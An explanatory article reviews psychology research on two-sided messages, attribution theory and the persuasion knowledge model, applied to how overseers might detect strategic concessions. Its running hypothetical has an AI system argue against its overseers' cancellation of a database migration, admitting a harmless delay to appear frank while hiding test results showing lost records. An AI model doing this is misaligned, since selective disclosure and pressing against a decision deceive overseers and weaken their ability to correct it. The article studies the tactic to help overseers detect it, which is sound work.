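# Persuasion knowledge and the detection of strategic concessions

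## What is a strategic concession, and why can admitting a weakness persuade?

A strategic concession is a weakness that a persuader admits because doing so makes the persuader more likely to succeed. A persuader is any person, organisation or AI system trying to change someone's belief or choice, and the audience is whoever the persuader addresses. Ancient Greek teachers of rhetoric considered it a skill to raise and answer an objection in advance. Psychologists have run experiments on the practice since the 1940s, mostly with advertisements, speeches and health campaigns, and have found that admitting a fault often makes a speaker more believable but does not reliably make the speaker more persuasive. Strategic concessions now also concern overseers, the people or AI systems responsible for judging an AI system's work or proposals and able to approve, correct or stop it. When an AI system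 argues for its own proposal and admits a weakness in it, the overseer has to decide how much weight to give the admission.

Suppose a company has an AI system migrating its customer records from an old database to a new one. Two-thirds of the way through, the overseers decide to cancel. The AI system replies with a memo giving six reasons to let it finish: most of the records have already moved, the supplier of the old database will soon stop issuing security fixes, the new database costs less to run, it answers searches faster, the staff have learned to use it, and going back would itself take weeks. The AI system then admits, in one sentence, that the migration will finish about three weeks late.

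An honest adviser could have written that sentence. Such an adviser would have looked for everything that counts against continuing, found the delay and nothing else of weight, and reported it because the overseers need it for their decision. A strategic adviser could have written the same sentence word for word. Suppose the AI system also holds test results showing that some records lost data on the way across. It leaves those out and picks the delay, which the overseers can already see on the schedule and which will hardly change their minds, because a memo with one fault in it reads as franker than a memo with none. The delay is real in both cases. A concession is strategic because of the reason for choosing it, and the overseers cannot read that reason off the page. (There is a milder case too, in which the AI system has nothing to hide and still puts the delay in for effect. That is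 also a strategic concession, but it does the overseers little harm.)

### One side or two

A one-sided message gives only the points in favour of its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions points against it. *Persuasive Effects of Two-Sided Social Marketing Messages* (Cornelis, 2013) uses a definition by the psychologist Carl Hovland, in which the communicator takes both sides into account but still favours one. The memo is two-sided in this sense, with six points for its conclusion and one against.

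A concession is a point that the persuader admits against their own conclusion. People often confuse concessions with caveats and balance. A caveat limits how far or how surely a claim holds ("the savings depend on next year's prices") and need not count against the conclusion. Balance is how much room and weight the whole message gives each side. A message can contain a concession and still be far from balanced, so an overseer can't conclude from one admitted drawback in a memo that the AI system has weighed both sides.

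Researchers also distinguish messages that rebut the point they admit, which they call refutational, from messages that admit it without rebutting it. Cornelis illustrates the second kind with the slogan of Buckley's Mixture, a Canadian cough syrup: "It tastes awful. And it works." The slogan doesn't deny or excuse the taste. Likewise, the AI system leaves its concession unrebutted if it only mentions the three-week delay. It rebuts the concession if it adds that the delay is harmless because the company has paid for the old database until the summer.

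### Why an admission makes the persuader more believable

The usual explanation comes from attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain others' behavior. When people hear a claim, they ask, perhaps only half-consciously, why the speaker made it. For an advertisement, the two obvious answers are that the advertiser wants to inform people about the product or wants to sell it.

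Harold Kelley, one of the theory's founders, described how people weigh such answers. Under his discounting principle, people give a possible cause less credit when another plausible cause is present. Praise from a seller is weak evidence of quality because a seller who wants the sale would praise the product anyway. Under his augmentation principle, when something happens despite a pressure against it, people give more credit to the remaining cause. Edward Jones and Keith Davis had proposed a related idea, correspondent inference, in 1965. Observers learn little about a person from behaviour that the situation would draw from almost anyone, and more from behaviour that goes against it.

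In the migration the reasoning runs like this.

1. The overseers expect an AI system that is defending its project to praise the project.
2. The six reasons fit that expectation. An honest adviser and a partisan would both have given them, so they do not help the overseers tell which one they are dealing with.
3. The sentence about the delay does not fit. A partisan, the overseers suppose, would have kept quiet, so they put the sentence down to honesty.
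4. Honesty belongs to the speaker and not to one sentence. The overseers therefore believe the six reasons somewhat more than they did, without having checked any of them.

A strategic persuader benefits from the last step. Cornelis describes the same step in advertising, where admitting a few shortcomings makes people more likely to believe the favourable claims. But the reasoning assumes that a partisan would have kept quiet about the weakness, and a partisan who has learned how concessions work would not. How far audiences allow for this depends on their persuasion knowledge, the research term for people's beliefs about persuaders' aims and tactics and about how to respond to them.

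Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested the account in an experiment published in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the set-up. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer threatened the local river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk polluting the river beyond repair. The experimenters worded the dispute so that readers started out neutral. Participants then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who took the environmental side. The experimenters varied the reasons readers might have had to expect this position. Some readers learned that the lawyer had past ties either to environmental interests or to industry. The experimenters also varied the audience for the speech, which was either the company's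 own workers or a crowd of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The speech persuaded readers more when the lawyer's past or the crowd had led them to expect the opposite position. When the speech matched their expectations, readers discounted it for one of two reasons. They thought a lawyer with environmental ties was sincere but had a biased view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. They thought a lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

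That distinction also applies to the memo. Admitting the delay is some evidence against a reporting bias, since it suggests that the AI system will pass on unwelcome facts. But even an honest admission is no evidence against a knowledge bias, because an AI system that has misjudged the migration can list every drawback it has found and still be wrong about it overall.

The lawyer also differs from the memo in that the lawyer took an entire position against apparent interest, whereas the AI system takes the position its overseers expect and departs from it for one sentence. The same inference may follow in both cases, but it would probably be weaker for the memo. The earlier evidence was also mixed. Wood lists nine studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally came across as more honest or expert and persuaded more. But few of those studies had measured what the audience expected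 or how it explained the speaker's position, and other experiments had not found the predicted effects.

People who come to trust a speaker this way also check the arguments less. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1995 experiment in which Joseph Priester and Richard Petty gave people either strong or weak arguments from a speaker who took the expected side or the unexpected one. When the speaker went against self-interest, people trusted the speaker more, and the quality of the arguments made less difference to what they concluded. This was clearest among people who do not much enjoy thinking things through. The others examined the arguments whichever side the speaker took. If a concession works like a whole position against self-interest, it could make the six reasons more credible and also make the overseers less likely to notice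 that two of them are poor.

Surprise alone does not produce this trust. In the first experiment that Petty and colleagues report, 66 students read the opening of a letter about who should get a university scholarship. Readers trusted a finalist more when he recommended a rival over himself. When a Black student recommended the children of alumni over minority students as a group, readers were surprised but did not trust him more, perhaps because going against one's own group can look as much like disloyalty as candour. In a second experiment, going against the group's interest made readers examine the arguments more closely. The gain in trust therefore depends on the audience having an obvious, flattering explanation for the speaker's behaviour. It is unclear whether overseers have such an explanation when an AI system admits a weakness, because few people hold settled views about what the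 system stands to lose by doing so.

### Other ways an admitted fault could help

A fault can also make a product look better without any inference about honesty. Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfinality*, showed 49 students a mouthwash label. One version promised that the mouthwash killed germs without burning; the other had the slogan "It burns – but it kills the germs." Students thought the harsher mouthwash was more harmful, and the more harmful they thought it was, the more effective they expected it to be. The sample is small, but the idea is familiar from bad-tasting medicine and high-calorie ice cream. An AI system could use it by explaining that the migration is late because it checks every record twice, which makes the delay another reason to continue.

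Cornelis reviews several more explanations. A message that mentions both sides is mildly surprising, which holds attention. A weak objection followed by its rebuttal may work like a vaccine, giving people practice at resisting stronger objections later. People also dislike pressure, so a persuader who acknowledges the other side may meet less resistance than one who seems to be forcing a conclusion on them. These explanations can all be true at once because they concern different effects. Surprise affects attention, practice affects resistance to later arguments, and attribution affects credibility.

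Eisend (2007), in *Understanding two-sided persuasion*, compared the explanations by pooling the results of earlier marketing experiments and using them to estimate a causal model for each theory. The attribution model was the simple one, and the results supported it throughout. All the others improved when Eisend added a route for people who gave the message little thought. The results suggest that these people go by how many arguments a message contains, while people who think harder go by how good the arguments are. An overseer with forty memos to read in a morning is probably in the first group, and may notice little more than that a memo gives six arguments in favor and one against.

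Evidence for the attribution model supports its account of what audiences do, but doesn't show whether they are right to do it. Most of the persuasive messages in this research were advertisements that an experimenter had written, so their admissions involved no real honesty or dishonesty that anyone could detect.

### What the admission costs

Admitting the delay can still do harm, because it gives overseers who had not noticed it a new reason to cancel. Kuster and Eisend's *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* describes this trade-off in advertising, in which people find the source of a two-sided message more credible but tend to like the message less.

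The evidence for the credibility gain is fairly consistent. One of the main sources for it is Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled experiments on two-sided advertising. Cornelis adds that it also found a strong effect on how novel people thought the advertisements were and how much attention they paid. But O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found almost no average difference in persuasion between two-sided and one-sided messages. They reanalysed 107 comparisons covering 20,111 people, and looked at beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour but not credibility. The average difference, expressed as a correlation where zero means that the two kinds of message persuade equally well, was −0.002. None of the thirty choices of message design that they reviewed, including humour, vividness and the strength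 of threats, had an average closer to zero.

They did not include Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, because it counted several measurements from the same participants as separate results. The objection is fair, but the two bodies of evidence do not really conflict. Admitting a fault can make a persuader more credible but no more persuasive if the added trust only offsets the harm done by the fault.

The effect also varies widely around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that the effect in a new study of the same sort could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.277 to 0.273, whereas the typical average across their thirty design choices was about 0.10. Some concessions hurt the persuader a good deal and others help by as much. This makes it hard to give advertisers a rule of thumb, and it should worry overseers because a strategic persuader does not pick a concession at random. An AI system with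 several true drawbacks to choose from, and some idea of what its overseers already know and care about, can pick one that is likely to help its case. The average of zero comes from concessions that experimenters chose, so it offers little reassurance about the ones a persuader would choose.

### When a concession pays

In *An Integrative Framework for Understanding Two-Sided Persuasion* (1994), Ayn Crowley and Wayne Hoyer tried to explain why the experiments had produced conflicting results. They combined attribution with the ideas about surprise and vaccination. In their framework, the effect of admitting a fault depends on how much unfavourable information the message contains, where it appears, how important the fault is, whether the persuader rebuts it, and whether the audience connects it with the product's other qualities, as people connect burning with killing germs.

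The theories differ on whether a message should rebut the weakness it admits. Rebuttal is necessary under the vaccination account, because an unanswered objection gives people no practice in answering. Attribution theory has no clear rule. A rebuttal limits the damage, but it could also make the admission look less candid and more like a set-up for the next argument. The pooled results favour rebuttal. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that messages which raised an opposing point without rebutting it were on average slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a disadvantage no larger than a correlation of about −0.05.

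*The impact of refutation on credibility* reports an experiment on the same question with 853 teenagers at five schools in Flanders. Each read a message against binge drinking or marijuana that conceded a point in the habit's favour, and half of the messages then rebutted that point. When the message against binge drinking relied on facts, rebuttal raised the credibility of the source from 4.83 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. When it relied on personal, emotional arguments, the source's credibility was already high without rebuttal (5.52), and rebuttal made no reliable difference. For marijuana, rebuttal made the emotional message itself more credible but had no reliable effect on the factual one. Because every message was two-sided, the experiment cannot show whether admitting a weakness persuades better than leaving it out.

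The attribution account also implies that an admission should add less credibility when the persuader had to make it. A health warning on a cigarette advertisement does not make the tobacco company seem honest, because everyone knows that the law requires it. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that audiences do give less credit to forced admissions than to voluntary ones. *The impact of refutation on credibility* extends the argument to topics that everyone knows have two sides, where people expect a persuader to mention the other side and so should give little credit for it. The teenagers did see marijuana as the more two-sided topic, but messages that conceded a point without refuting it had a source credibility of about 5.2 on both topics, averaged over the factual and emotional versions. This is a weak test because the researchers did not ask whether the admissions seemed voluntary, but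 it gives no sign that the teenagers gave less credit to admissions they could have expected.

The AI system admitted that the migration was three weeks late, but the overseers had the schedule and would have found the delay themselves. Attribution theory implies that the admission should have added almost nothing to the system's credibility, provided that the overseers considered what else it could have said about the schedule.

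## What does the persuasion knowledge model say?

Overseers will consider what else the AI system could have said only if they have some idea of how persuaders work. Most adults do, after years of dealing with advertisers, salespeople and friends who want favours. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) complained that theories of persuasion had ignored this knowledge. They proposed a model of how people develop beliefs about persuaders' goals and tactics, and use those beliefs when someone tries to persuade them.

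Peter Wright had started on the idea in 1986 with what he called the "schemer schema". A schema is a mental outline of a familiar kind of person or event. Everyday Psych's *The Schemer's Schema* describes this one as our picture of people who try to take advantage of us and how we expect them to behave. Someone with this schema may hear a car salesperson's opening compliment as the start of the sales pitch. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems's *The Washing Knowledge Model* presents the 1994 model as an extension of Wright's work on consumers' scepticism. The later model is much broader because it also covers persuaders who are not scheming and audiences who end up agreeing with them.

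### Two parties and what they know

Friestad and Wright's model has two parties, a persuader (the "agent") and an audience (the "target"), each with its own goals. In the migration, the AI system is trying to get permission to finish, and the overseers are trying to make the right decision about the customer records. These goals may well coincide, since finishing could be best for the company.

Friestad and Wright also distinguish the persuasion episode from the persuasion attempt. The episode is what the audience can observe, such as one advertisement or one conversation with a salesperson. The attempt is the audience's interpretation of the persuader's efforts, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that it can include many messages over time. The memo is one episode, and an overseer who reads it alone sees a frank sentence. But suppose the AI system's weekly reports had each admitted a small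 problem that the overseers could have found for themselves. An overseer who connects the memo with those reports may see a months-long attempt to build a reputation for frankness.

Both parties draw on knowledge about persuasion, about each other and about the topic. For the memo, this might include the following.

| Knowledge about | The AI system | The overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A memo with one fault in it reads as franker than a memo with none | Persuaders sometimes admit a small fault in order to seem frank |
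| The other party | What the overseers have already seen and what worries them | How accurate the AI system's past reports were and what it may be trying to achieve |
| The topic | How the migration is going, including the tests that found lost data | The schedule, the budget and what the company needs the records for |

The AI system ran the tests, so it knows far more about the topic than its overseers do. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic, as with a new kind of product. Overseers who can't inspect the database would therefore judge the memo partly by how it argues, and the AI system may know more about persuasion too. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, cite Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's argument that chatbots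 can learn which replies lead to a sale by drawing on more conversations than any one person could have.

Persuasion knowledge consists of several kinds of beliefs. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, include beliefs about which tactics marketers use, how these affect attention, interest or emotion, when they are effective or appropriate, and what firms hope to gain. *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* adds beliefs about one's own aims and methods in dealing with persuaders. These beliefs count as persuasion knowledge even if they are false. For example, an overseer could mistakenly believe that software has no reason to persuade anyone, and conclude that any fault it reports must be reported honestly.

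### From noticing a sentence to responding to it

An overseer first has to see something in the memo as a deliberate choice. The sentence about the delay might stand out this way, because it is the only admission and it comes after six reasons for continuing. An overseer who has never thought of candour as a persuasion tactic will take it as news about the schedule and read on. One who knows the tactic but is busy may do the same, since Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people use persuasion knowledge less when their minds are occupied and the persuader's motive is hidden.

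If the sentence does stand out, the overseer can ask what it is for. Knowledge of persuasion suggests that the sentence may be there to win trust, and knowledge of the schedule suggests that the AI system gave up very little by including it. Knowledge of the AI system is the hardest to get. The overseer would like to know whether it often writes this way, and whether it has any aim in finishing beyond doing what the company asked.

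The overseer can then judge the tactic. In the model, people judge both whether a tactic works and whether it is appropriate. The overseer may find the sentence too clumsy to work, or may notice having warmed to the memo after reading it. An effective tactic can also be perfectly fair, as when an honest adviser puts the main drawback where nobody can miss it. According to Chen Xing's notes, experienced consumers may even prefer a skilled attempt that they can recognise as a good move. Whether the memo's tactic is fair depends on the test results that the AI system left out. The overseer doesn't know about those results, and so can't judge the tactic's fairness from the memo alone.

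Friestad and Wright use the term "coping" for all the ways the overseer might respond to the sentence. The overseer could set aside whatever trust it produced and judge the six reasons as if the memo had admitted nothing. It would be more useful to ask for every problem the AI system has found, and the system would then have to either produce the test results or deceive its overseers outright. The overseer could also cancel the project out of irritation, or approve it after deciding that the sentence was salesmanship for a sound plan.

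### The change of meaning

When someone first understands a feature of a message as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. Friestad and Wright call this the change of meaning. Gurney and colleagues illustrate it with a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a sanitary inspection grade. A diner who has never thought about why a business might leave out a grade may take the gap for an oversight or a technical glitch, while one who has may see it as a deliberate attempt to hide something.

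The sentence about the delay can change in the same way. At first, the overseer can take it as evidence that the migration is three weeks late and that the writer owns up to faults. Once the overseer realises that a partisan might have written the same sentence, it is evidence only of the delay. The delay still counts against continuing, but the overseer should give the six reasons the same weight they would have had without the admission.

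*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how people who detect a tactic may resist the message and then generalise to beliefs such as "all advertising is untruthful". An overseer who generalised in this way about an AI system could dismiss its next warning as well as its next sales pitch.

Whether the meaning changes can depend on how the message is delivered as well as on what the audience knows. In three experiments, Gurney and colleagues had people judge a restaurant or a dog-walker from either an ordinary listing or a conversation, with some information missing. People judged the business more harshly, and were more likely to remember that something was missing, when the information was left out of a conversation. Their ideas about why it was missing seemed to explain the difference. The results held for recorded phone calls, chats and written scripts, and for conversations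 with the Google Assistant. This is mildly encouraging for overseers who question an AI system in conversation. But a diner can ask for the grade and hear the restaurant avoid the question, while the overseers of the migration had no reason to ask about lost data.

The model also implies that tactics lose their effect as consumers learn to recognise them. According to Chen Xing's notes, some research findings may therefore hold only for the period in which the research was done. Readers who have grown up with self-mocking advertisements may not respond to an admitted fault as people did in the earliest experiments on two-sided messages.

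### Why coping can mean agreeing

In the model, "coping" means whatever people do to pursue their own goals while someone is trying to persuade them, not just defend themselves. Their goals include forming a sound opinion of the product or proposal and of the persuader. They may also want to get better at dealing with persuasion.

These goals can lead to different conclusions about the same memo. The overseers might let the migration finish because most of the records have already moved, but also check the AI system's next memo far more closely. Chen Xing's notes suggest that people put more effort into judging a persuader who is unfamiliar or whom they will have to deal with again, and both could apply here. If the company plans to give the same AI system its payroll next, what the memo reveals about the system's habits may matter more than three weeks on a database.

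Recognising a tactic is therefore not in itself a reason to resist it. In Gurney and colleagues' account of the model, people can be open to a business that seems to be helping them reach their goals, and sceptical of one that seems to put its own goals first. Isaac and Grayson, in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that people who use persuasion knowledge can even come to see a persuader as more credible. How often an audience resists is therefore a poor guide to how well it copes. If the tests had found no lost data, an overseer who spotted the concession, asked for the results and approved the migration would have coped just as well as one who uncovered a real problem and cancelled.

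### How researchers measure persuasion knowledge

Researchers have no standard measure of persuasion knowledge. A 2015 review by Ham, Nelson and Das, summarised by Nielsen and colleagues, sorted the existing measures into two groups. Some treat persuasion knowledge as a lasting trait, the understanding a person has built up over a lifetime, and others as a temporary state that a particular message sets off. *Advertising and Persuasion Knowledge* (Buvár, 2021) reviewed 221 publications from 2015 to 2020, the great majority of which were experiments on the temporary state.

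Researchers can measure persuasion knowledge by asking people to rate their own. In *The robotic mentalist*, these ratings made no significant difference to how credible participants found a robot, or to how its credibility depended on the intentions of the organisation behind it. This is a weak test, because a manipulative organisation did not lower the robot's credibility. Still, self-ratings may reflect confidence more than skill, which would make them a risky basis for choosing overseers.

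Researchers usually measure the state by showing people a message and then asking about it. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* used a television item about a shoe brand. Adolescents rated their agreement with statements about the item on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.43 for the view that it was advertising and 5.31 for the view that its purpose was to influence them or sell the shoes. They also answered separate questions about whether the item was honest, trustworthy and convincing. Researchers call recognising advertising and its purpose conceptual persuasion knowledge, and they call judgements such as whether it is honest attitudinal persuasion knowledge. A person can have either kind without the other, but the conceptual kind often leads to the attitudinal kind. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents'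 Knowledge* cites research on children aged eight and nine who played a game made to promote a brand. Only those who saw the game as a type of advertising were more sceptical about it.

Other measures use direct questions about manipulation. In a preliminary test, Kirmani and Zhu asked students how far a claim about a camera was an attempt to persuade by inappropriate, unfair or manipulative means. The claim reported a study's results, and the average answer was 5.33 out of seven when the camera company had done the study itself and 4.30 when the source was *Consumer Reports*, an independent product-testing magazine. The question combines recognising a persuasion attempt with disapproving of it, so someone who saw the attempt but thought it fair would get a low score.

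Their main experiment also included a measure that did not mention persuasion. After reading an advertisement for the camera, 129 students wrote down every thought they had about it, and coders counted those that showed suspicion of the company's motives or doubt about its claims. One student, for example, wondered which "leading brands" the company meant. The coders agreed closely (reliability 0.94) but found few such thoughts. Students who read about the company's own study averaged fewer than one, out of about four thoughts in all, and the wide spread suggests that many wrote none. Yet when a questionnaire asked the same students how deceptive the advertisement was, their average answer was close to four out of seven. Most of them would probably seem mildly suspicious from the questionnaire but not from their written thoughts.

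Both results could be misleading. A question about deception can create the suspicion it is meant to detect, while lists of thoughts leave out whatever people don't write down, including reactions they are not aware of. Some scales also mix recognition with criticism. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention*, published in July 2026, used seven questions that covered both, including one about whether the way a post tried to persuade people seemed acceptable. A single score from such a scale wouldn't show that an overseer recognised the memo's concession as a tactic but had no objection to it. The unprompted thoughts are probably closest to an overseer's situation, since a memo doesn't come with questions about whether it is deceptive.

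### What the pooled studies found

After pooling the experiments on two-sided advertising, Martin Eisend worked with Farid Tarrahi to pool the research on persuasion knowledge. Their *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) notes that in most studies persuasion knowledge increased coping and made people judge marketers' actions less favourably, but that the findings varied considerably. A consultant's blog post, Rimtailing's *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (2022), gives the number of data sets as 171 and reports that persuasion knowledge halves the persuasive effect of advertising. That would be a large effect, but this second-hand figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

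Research on labels that tell people when content is paid for points the same way. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 57 data sets from 61 papers and found that such labels increased recognition, persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered the credibility of the content and people's opinion of the brand.

Averages like these can't show whether persuasion knowledge makes people better judges. Suppose one audience believes every advertisement half as much, while another ignores the misleading half of the advertisements and fully believes the honest half. The average drop in persuasion would be the same, but only the second audience would have discernment, the ability to respond differently to honest and misleading messages.

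The size of the drop may also depend partly on how researchers bring persuasion knowledge to mind. Isaac and Grayson (2020) point out in *Priming Skepticism* that experimenters often use material about the bad motives behind advertising. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, they compared this with balanced material that also covered good motives, and found that the one-sided material could produce more scepticism. Some of the apparent effect of persuasion knowledge may therefore come from hearing only about bad motives.

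Practice seems to build persuasion knowledge, but only up to a point. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, used 162 data sets from 140 papers to relate people's persuasion knowledge to advertising spending. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending up to a certain level, then began to fall. Advertising spending differs greatly from an AI system's memos, but the result is a reason to doubt that overseers will keep getting better at spotting tactics just by reading more memos.

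### What the model leaves open

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the field with studying effects that apply to traditional advertising, but argue that it needs more theory to explain them. This criticism rests on a distinction that Gal, Calder and Sternthal draw in *Three strategies for claiming research progress* between showing that an effect reliably occurs and explaining when and how it occurs. For example, the model implies that an overseer who recognises the concession as a tactic will see it differently (the change of meaning), but it doesn't predict whether the overseer will then trust the AI system slightly less, much less, or more for having argued well.

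The model does not predict a single response to persuasion, which is reasonable because people with different goals ought to respond differently. But this flexibility makes the model hard to refute, because resistance, agreement and indifference are all consistent with it.

Isaac and Calder suggest using dual-process theories, which separate quick, effortless judgments from slower, deliberate ones. Such a theory might predict that a hurried overseer would become generally distrustful at any hint of salesmanship, while one with time to think would work out what the admission was still good evidence of.

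They also want researchers to look beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, in which a company builds persuasion into material that people read or watch for its own sake. The original model applies only when people recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. As Nielsen and colleagues explain, Isaac and Calder argue that people who don't recognise this may still respond based on associations or general beliefs about the media. The memo is more like content marketing than a television commercial. Overseers may take it for a progress report, in which case they have no reason to ask why it includes the sentence about the delay.

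Ham, Nelson and Das had a different complaint, that researchers study what audiences know about persuasion but largely neglect what persuaders know. This gap is serious for concessions because persuaders can adapt to a suspicious audience. Nielsen and colleagues give an example from environmental marketing. Many customers have learned to suspect greenwashing, in which companies present themselves as greener than they are. Some companies have responded by "greenhushing", or concealing their environmental practices for fear of being accused of greenwashing. Something similar could happen if overseers treated every small admission as a ploy. A strategic AI system could switch to larger admissions or make none at all, and an honest one might stop reporting small faults its overseers needed to know about.

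## When do people suspect a persuader's motives?

An overseer who knows about persuasion tactics may still not think of them while reading the memo. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that people use such knowledge when they infer an ulterior motive, an aim other than informing or helping them. This inference depends on whether the motive comes easily to mind and whether the person has attention to spare.

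Campbell and Kirmani tested when people suspect a persuader's motives, using a salesperson who flatters a customer. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the timing of the compliment determined how easily the motive came to mind. The salesperson's wish for a sale is obvious before the purchase, but the same compliment has no obvious purpose once the customer has paid. To vary attention, Campbell and Kirmani compared customers, who were busy with the conversation, with observers, who only had to follow it.

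When the motive was obvious, customers and observers both used their persuasion knowledge and thought the salesperson less sincere. When the motive was less obvious, the busy customers were less likely than the observers to suspect one and judged the salesperson more sincere. The memo's concession is more like the compliment after the purchase, because an admission appears to work against the person making it.

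Campbell and Kirmani also found that busy customers became more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had first made them think about persuaders' motives. This supports the attention account. Customers, unlike observers, receive the compliment and may want to believe it, but a reminder about motives doesn't make it any less pleasant to hear. After thinking about unrelated ideas, even observers with attention to spare could fail to suspect the salesperson.

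According to Chen Xing's notes, reminding people about motives made them suspicious, but reminding them about tactics in general did not. If the same holds when the persuader is an AI system, an overseer who has memorised a list of persuasion tactics could still miss a strategic concession because they have no idea why the system would be trying to persuade anyone.

### A first impression and a revision

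Campbell and Kirmani's explanation relies on a two-stage account of how people judge others. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of course notes, describes the first stage, characterisation, as perceptual and automatic. For example, someone who says pleasant things seems pleasant. In the second stage, correction, people think deliberately about what else could explain the behaviour, such as a sales commission. A busy person completes the first stage but may not reach the second.

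In the first stage, an overseer reading the memo forms the impression that its writer is frank. In the second, the overseer would recall that the delay was already on the schedule. Stopping after the first stage favours the AI system, because it leaves the overseer with the impression a strategic persuader would want to create.

Revising an impression may not erase it either. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery from stores with an obvious reason to flatter. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* reports that people discounted the compliments but kept their favourable first reaction alongside the more sceptical judgement. In one experiment, described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), 54 per cent of people who had to choose straight after seeing the flattering store's leaflet picked its coupon, compared with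 80 per cent of those who chose after a delay. An overseer could likewise decide that the memo's frankness was salesmanship, but days later have only a vague sense that the system is honest with people.

### What brings a motive to mind

Some features of a message suggest a motive on their own. *Taking the Target's Perspective* (Kirmani and Campbell, 2009) lists many that researchers have identified, including biased sources, rhetorical questions, attacks on a competitor, promises to give to charity and a "basic" model loaded with expensive extras. None of these is an admission of a fault. *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings* (Main, Guo and White, 2019) cites DeCarlo's 2005 research for the more general point that people suspect an ulterior motive when a salesperson's behaviour seems inauthentic or self-serving.

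People can also become suspicious when a persuader tries too hard. Consumers tend to treat heavy spending on promotion as a sign of a good product, until the spending is so heavy that they wonder what is wrong with the product. Too many arguments can have a similar effect. Nordmo and Selart (2015), in *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, describe earlier experiments in which people knew that the source wanted to persuade them. Three claims worked better than two or four, because the fourth made people sceptical. But when people were under mental strain, the fourth claim still made the message more persuasive, as the two-stage account would predict. The memo's six reasons might therefore impress a hurried overseer but make one with more time suspicious.

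Nordmo and Selart's experiments compared praise with criticism. Norwegian students read claims about an ocean-farming company's environmental record. Some claims were positive, for example that the company had paid to restore ten square kilometres of ocean floor and had switched to solar power. Others were negative, for example that it had destroyed ten square kilometres of ocean floor, and that its farmed fish were escaping and spreading lice that harmed wild salmon. The negative claims made students considerably more sceptical and more aware that someone was trying to persuade them.

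A concession does not necessarily raise suspicion just because it is negative. The students were reading an attack on a company, and people who attack a company usually want something. The AI system was criticising its own project, which makes its motive harder to guess. A second result may be more relevant. Adding weak claims, such as one about slightly greener light bulbs in the offices, made people more aware of the persuasion attempt only if they strongly disliked being pushed. A trivial concession might look odd to overseers who share that dislike, while others might not notice it.

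### The audience's frame of mind

People can disagree about whether the same message is manipulative. Kirmani and Zhu showed this in their experiment with the camera advertisement. They first asked students to write about either their hopes or their duties. Thinking about hopes puts people in what psychologists call a promotion focus, in which they look for gains, while thinking about duties puts them in a prevention focus, in which they try to avoid losses and mistakes. The students then read one of three versions of a claim that the camera took better pictures than its rivals, and rated the brand from one to seven.

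| Claim in the advertisement | Rating after writing about hopes | Rating after writing about duties |
|---|---|---|
| Independent study, rival brands named | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Independent study, only "the leading brand" | 4.41 | 3.23 |
| Company's own study, only "the leading brand" | 2.89 | 3.21 |

The two groups differed reliably only on the middle claim, which could be a fair summary or a way of hiding a weak comparison. Both groups wrote down about the same number of thoughts, so the cautious students do not seem to have thought harder, but they were more inclined to see manipulation in an unclear claim. Suspicion therefore depends on what people are worried about as well as how much attention they have to spare.

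News about another company can have the same effect. In a second experiment, 82 students saw the version with the unclear claim, some of them after reading an article about a semiconductor company whose chief executive had reported invented profits. Among students who had not read the article, those thinking about hopes again rated the camera higher than those thinking about duties (3.55 against 2.03). Among students who had read it, the two groups rated the camera about equally low (2.42 and 2.46), although the fraud had nothing to do with cameras or advertising.

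This suspicion was selective. In a third experiment, with 115 students, the fraud article raised the manipulativeness ratings of unclear claims from 4.16 to 4.80 but didn't reliably change those of plain descriptions of the camera's resolution and zoom. Because the camera was fictional, the experiment couldn't show whether the suspicious students were right. People may be more suspicious of unclear claims without being any better at telling which of them are misleading.

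An admitted weakness is unclear in the same way. Overseers whose job is to prevent failures probably resemble the cautious students, so they would be more likely to notice strategic concessions but also to suspect honest ones. A morning news story about another company's AI system could even change how they read the memo.

### Suspicion without a motive

People can suspect motives that aren't there, although most of these studies focus on the danger of missing a tactic. Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke reported evidence of this in 2007 and called it the "sinister attribution error". In *Christmas Clerks Beware*, Chan (2006) describes how 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk on a Canadian campus. The salesperson told some students before they paid, and others afterwards, that the sunglasses looked good and suited them. The rest got friendly conversation but no compliment. The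 students then rated how much they trusted the salesperson, and compliments aroused distrust even when given after the sale.

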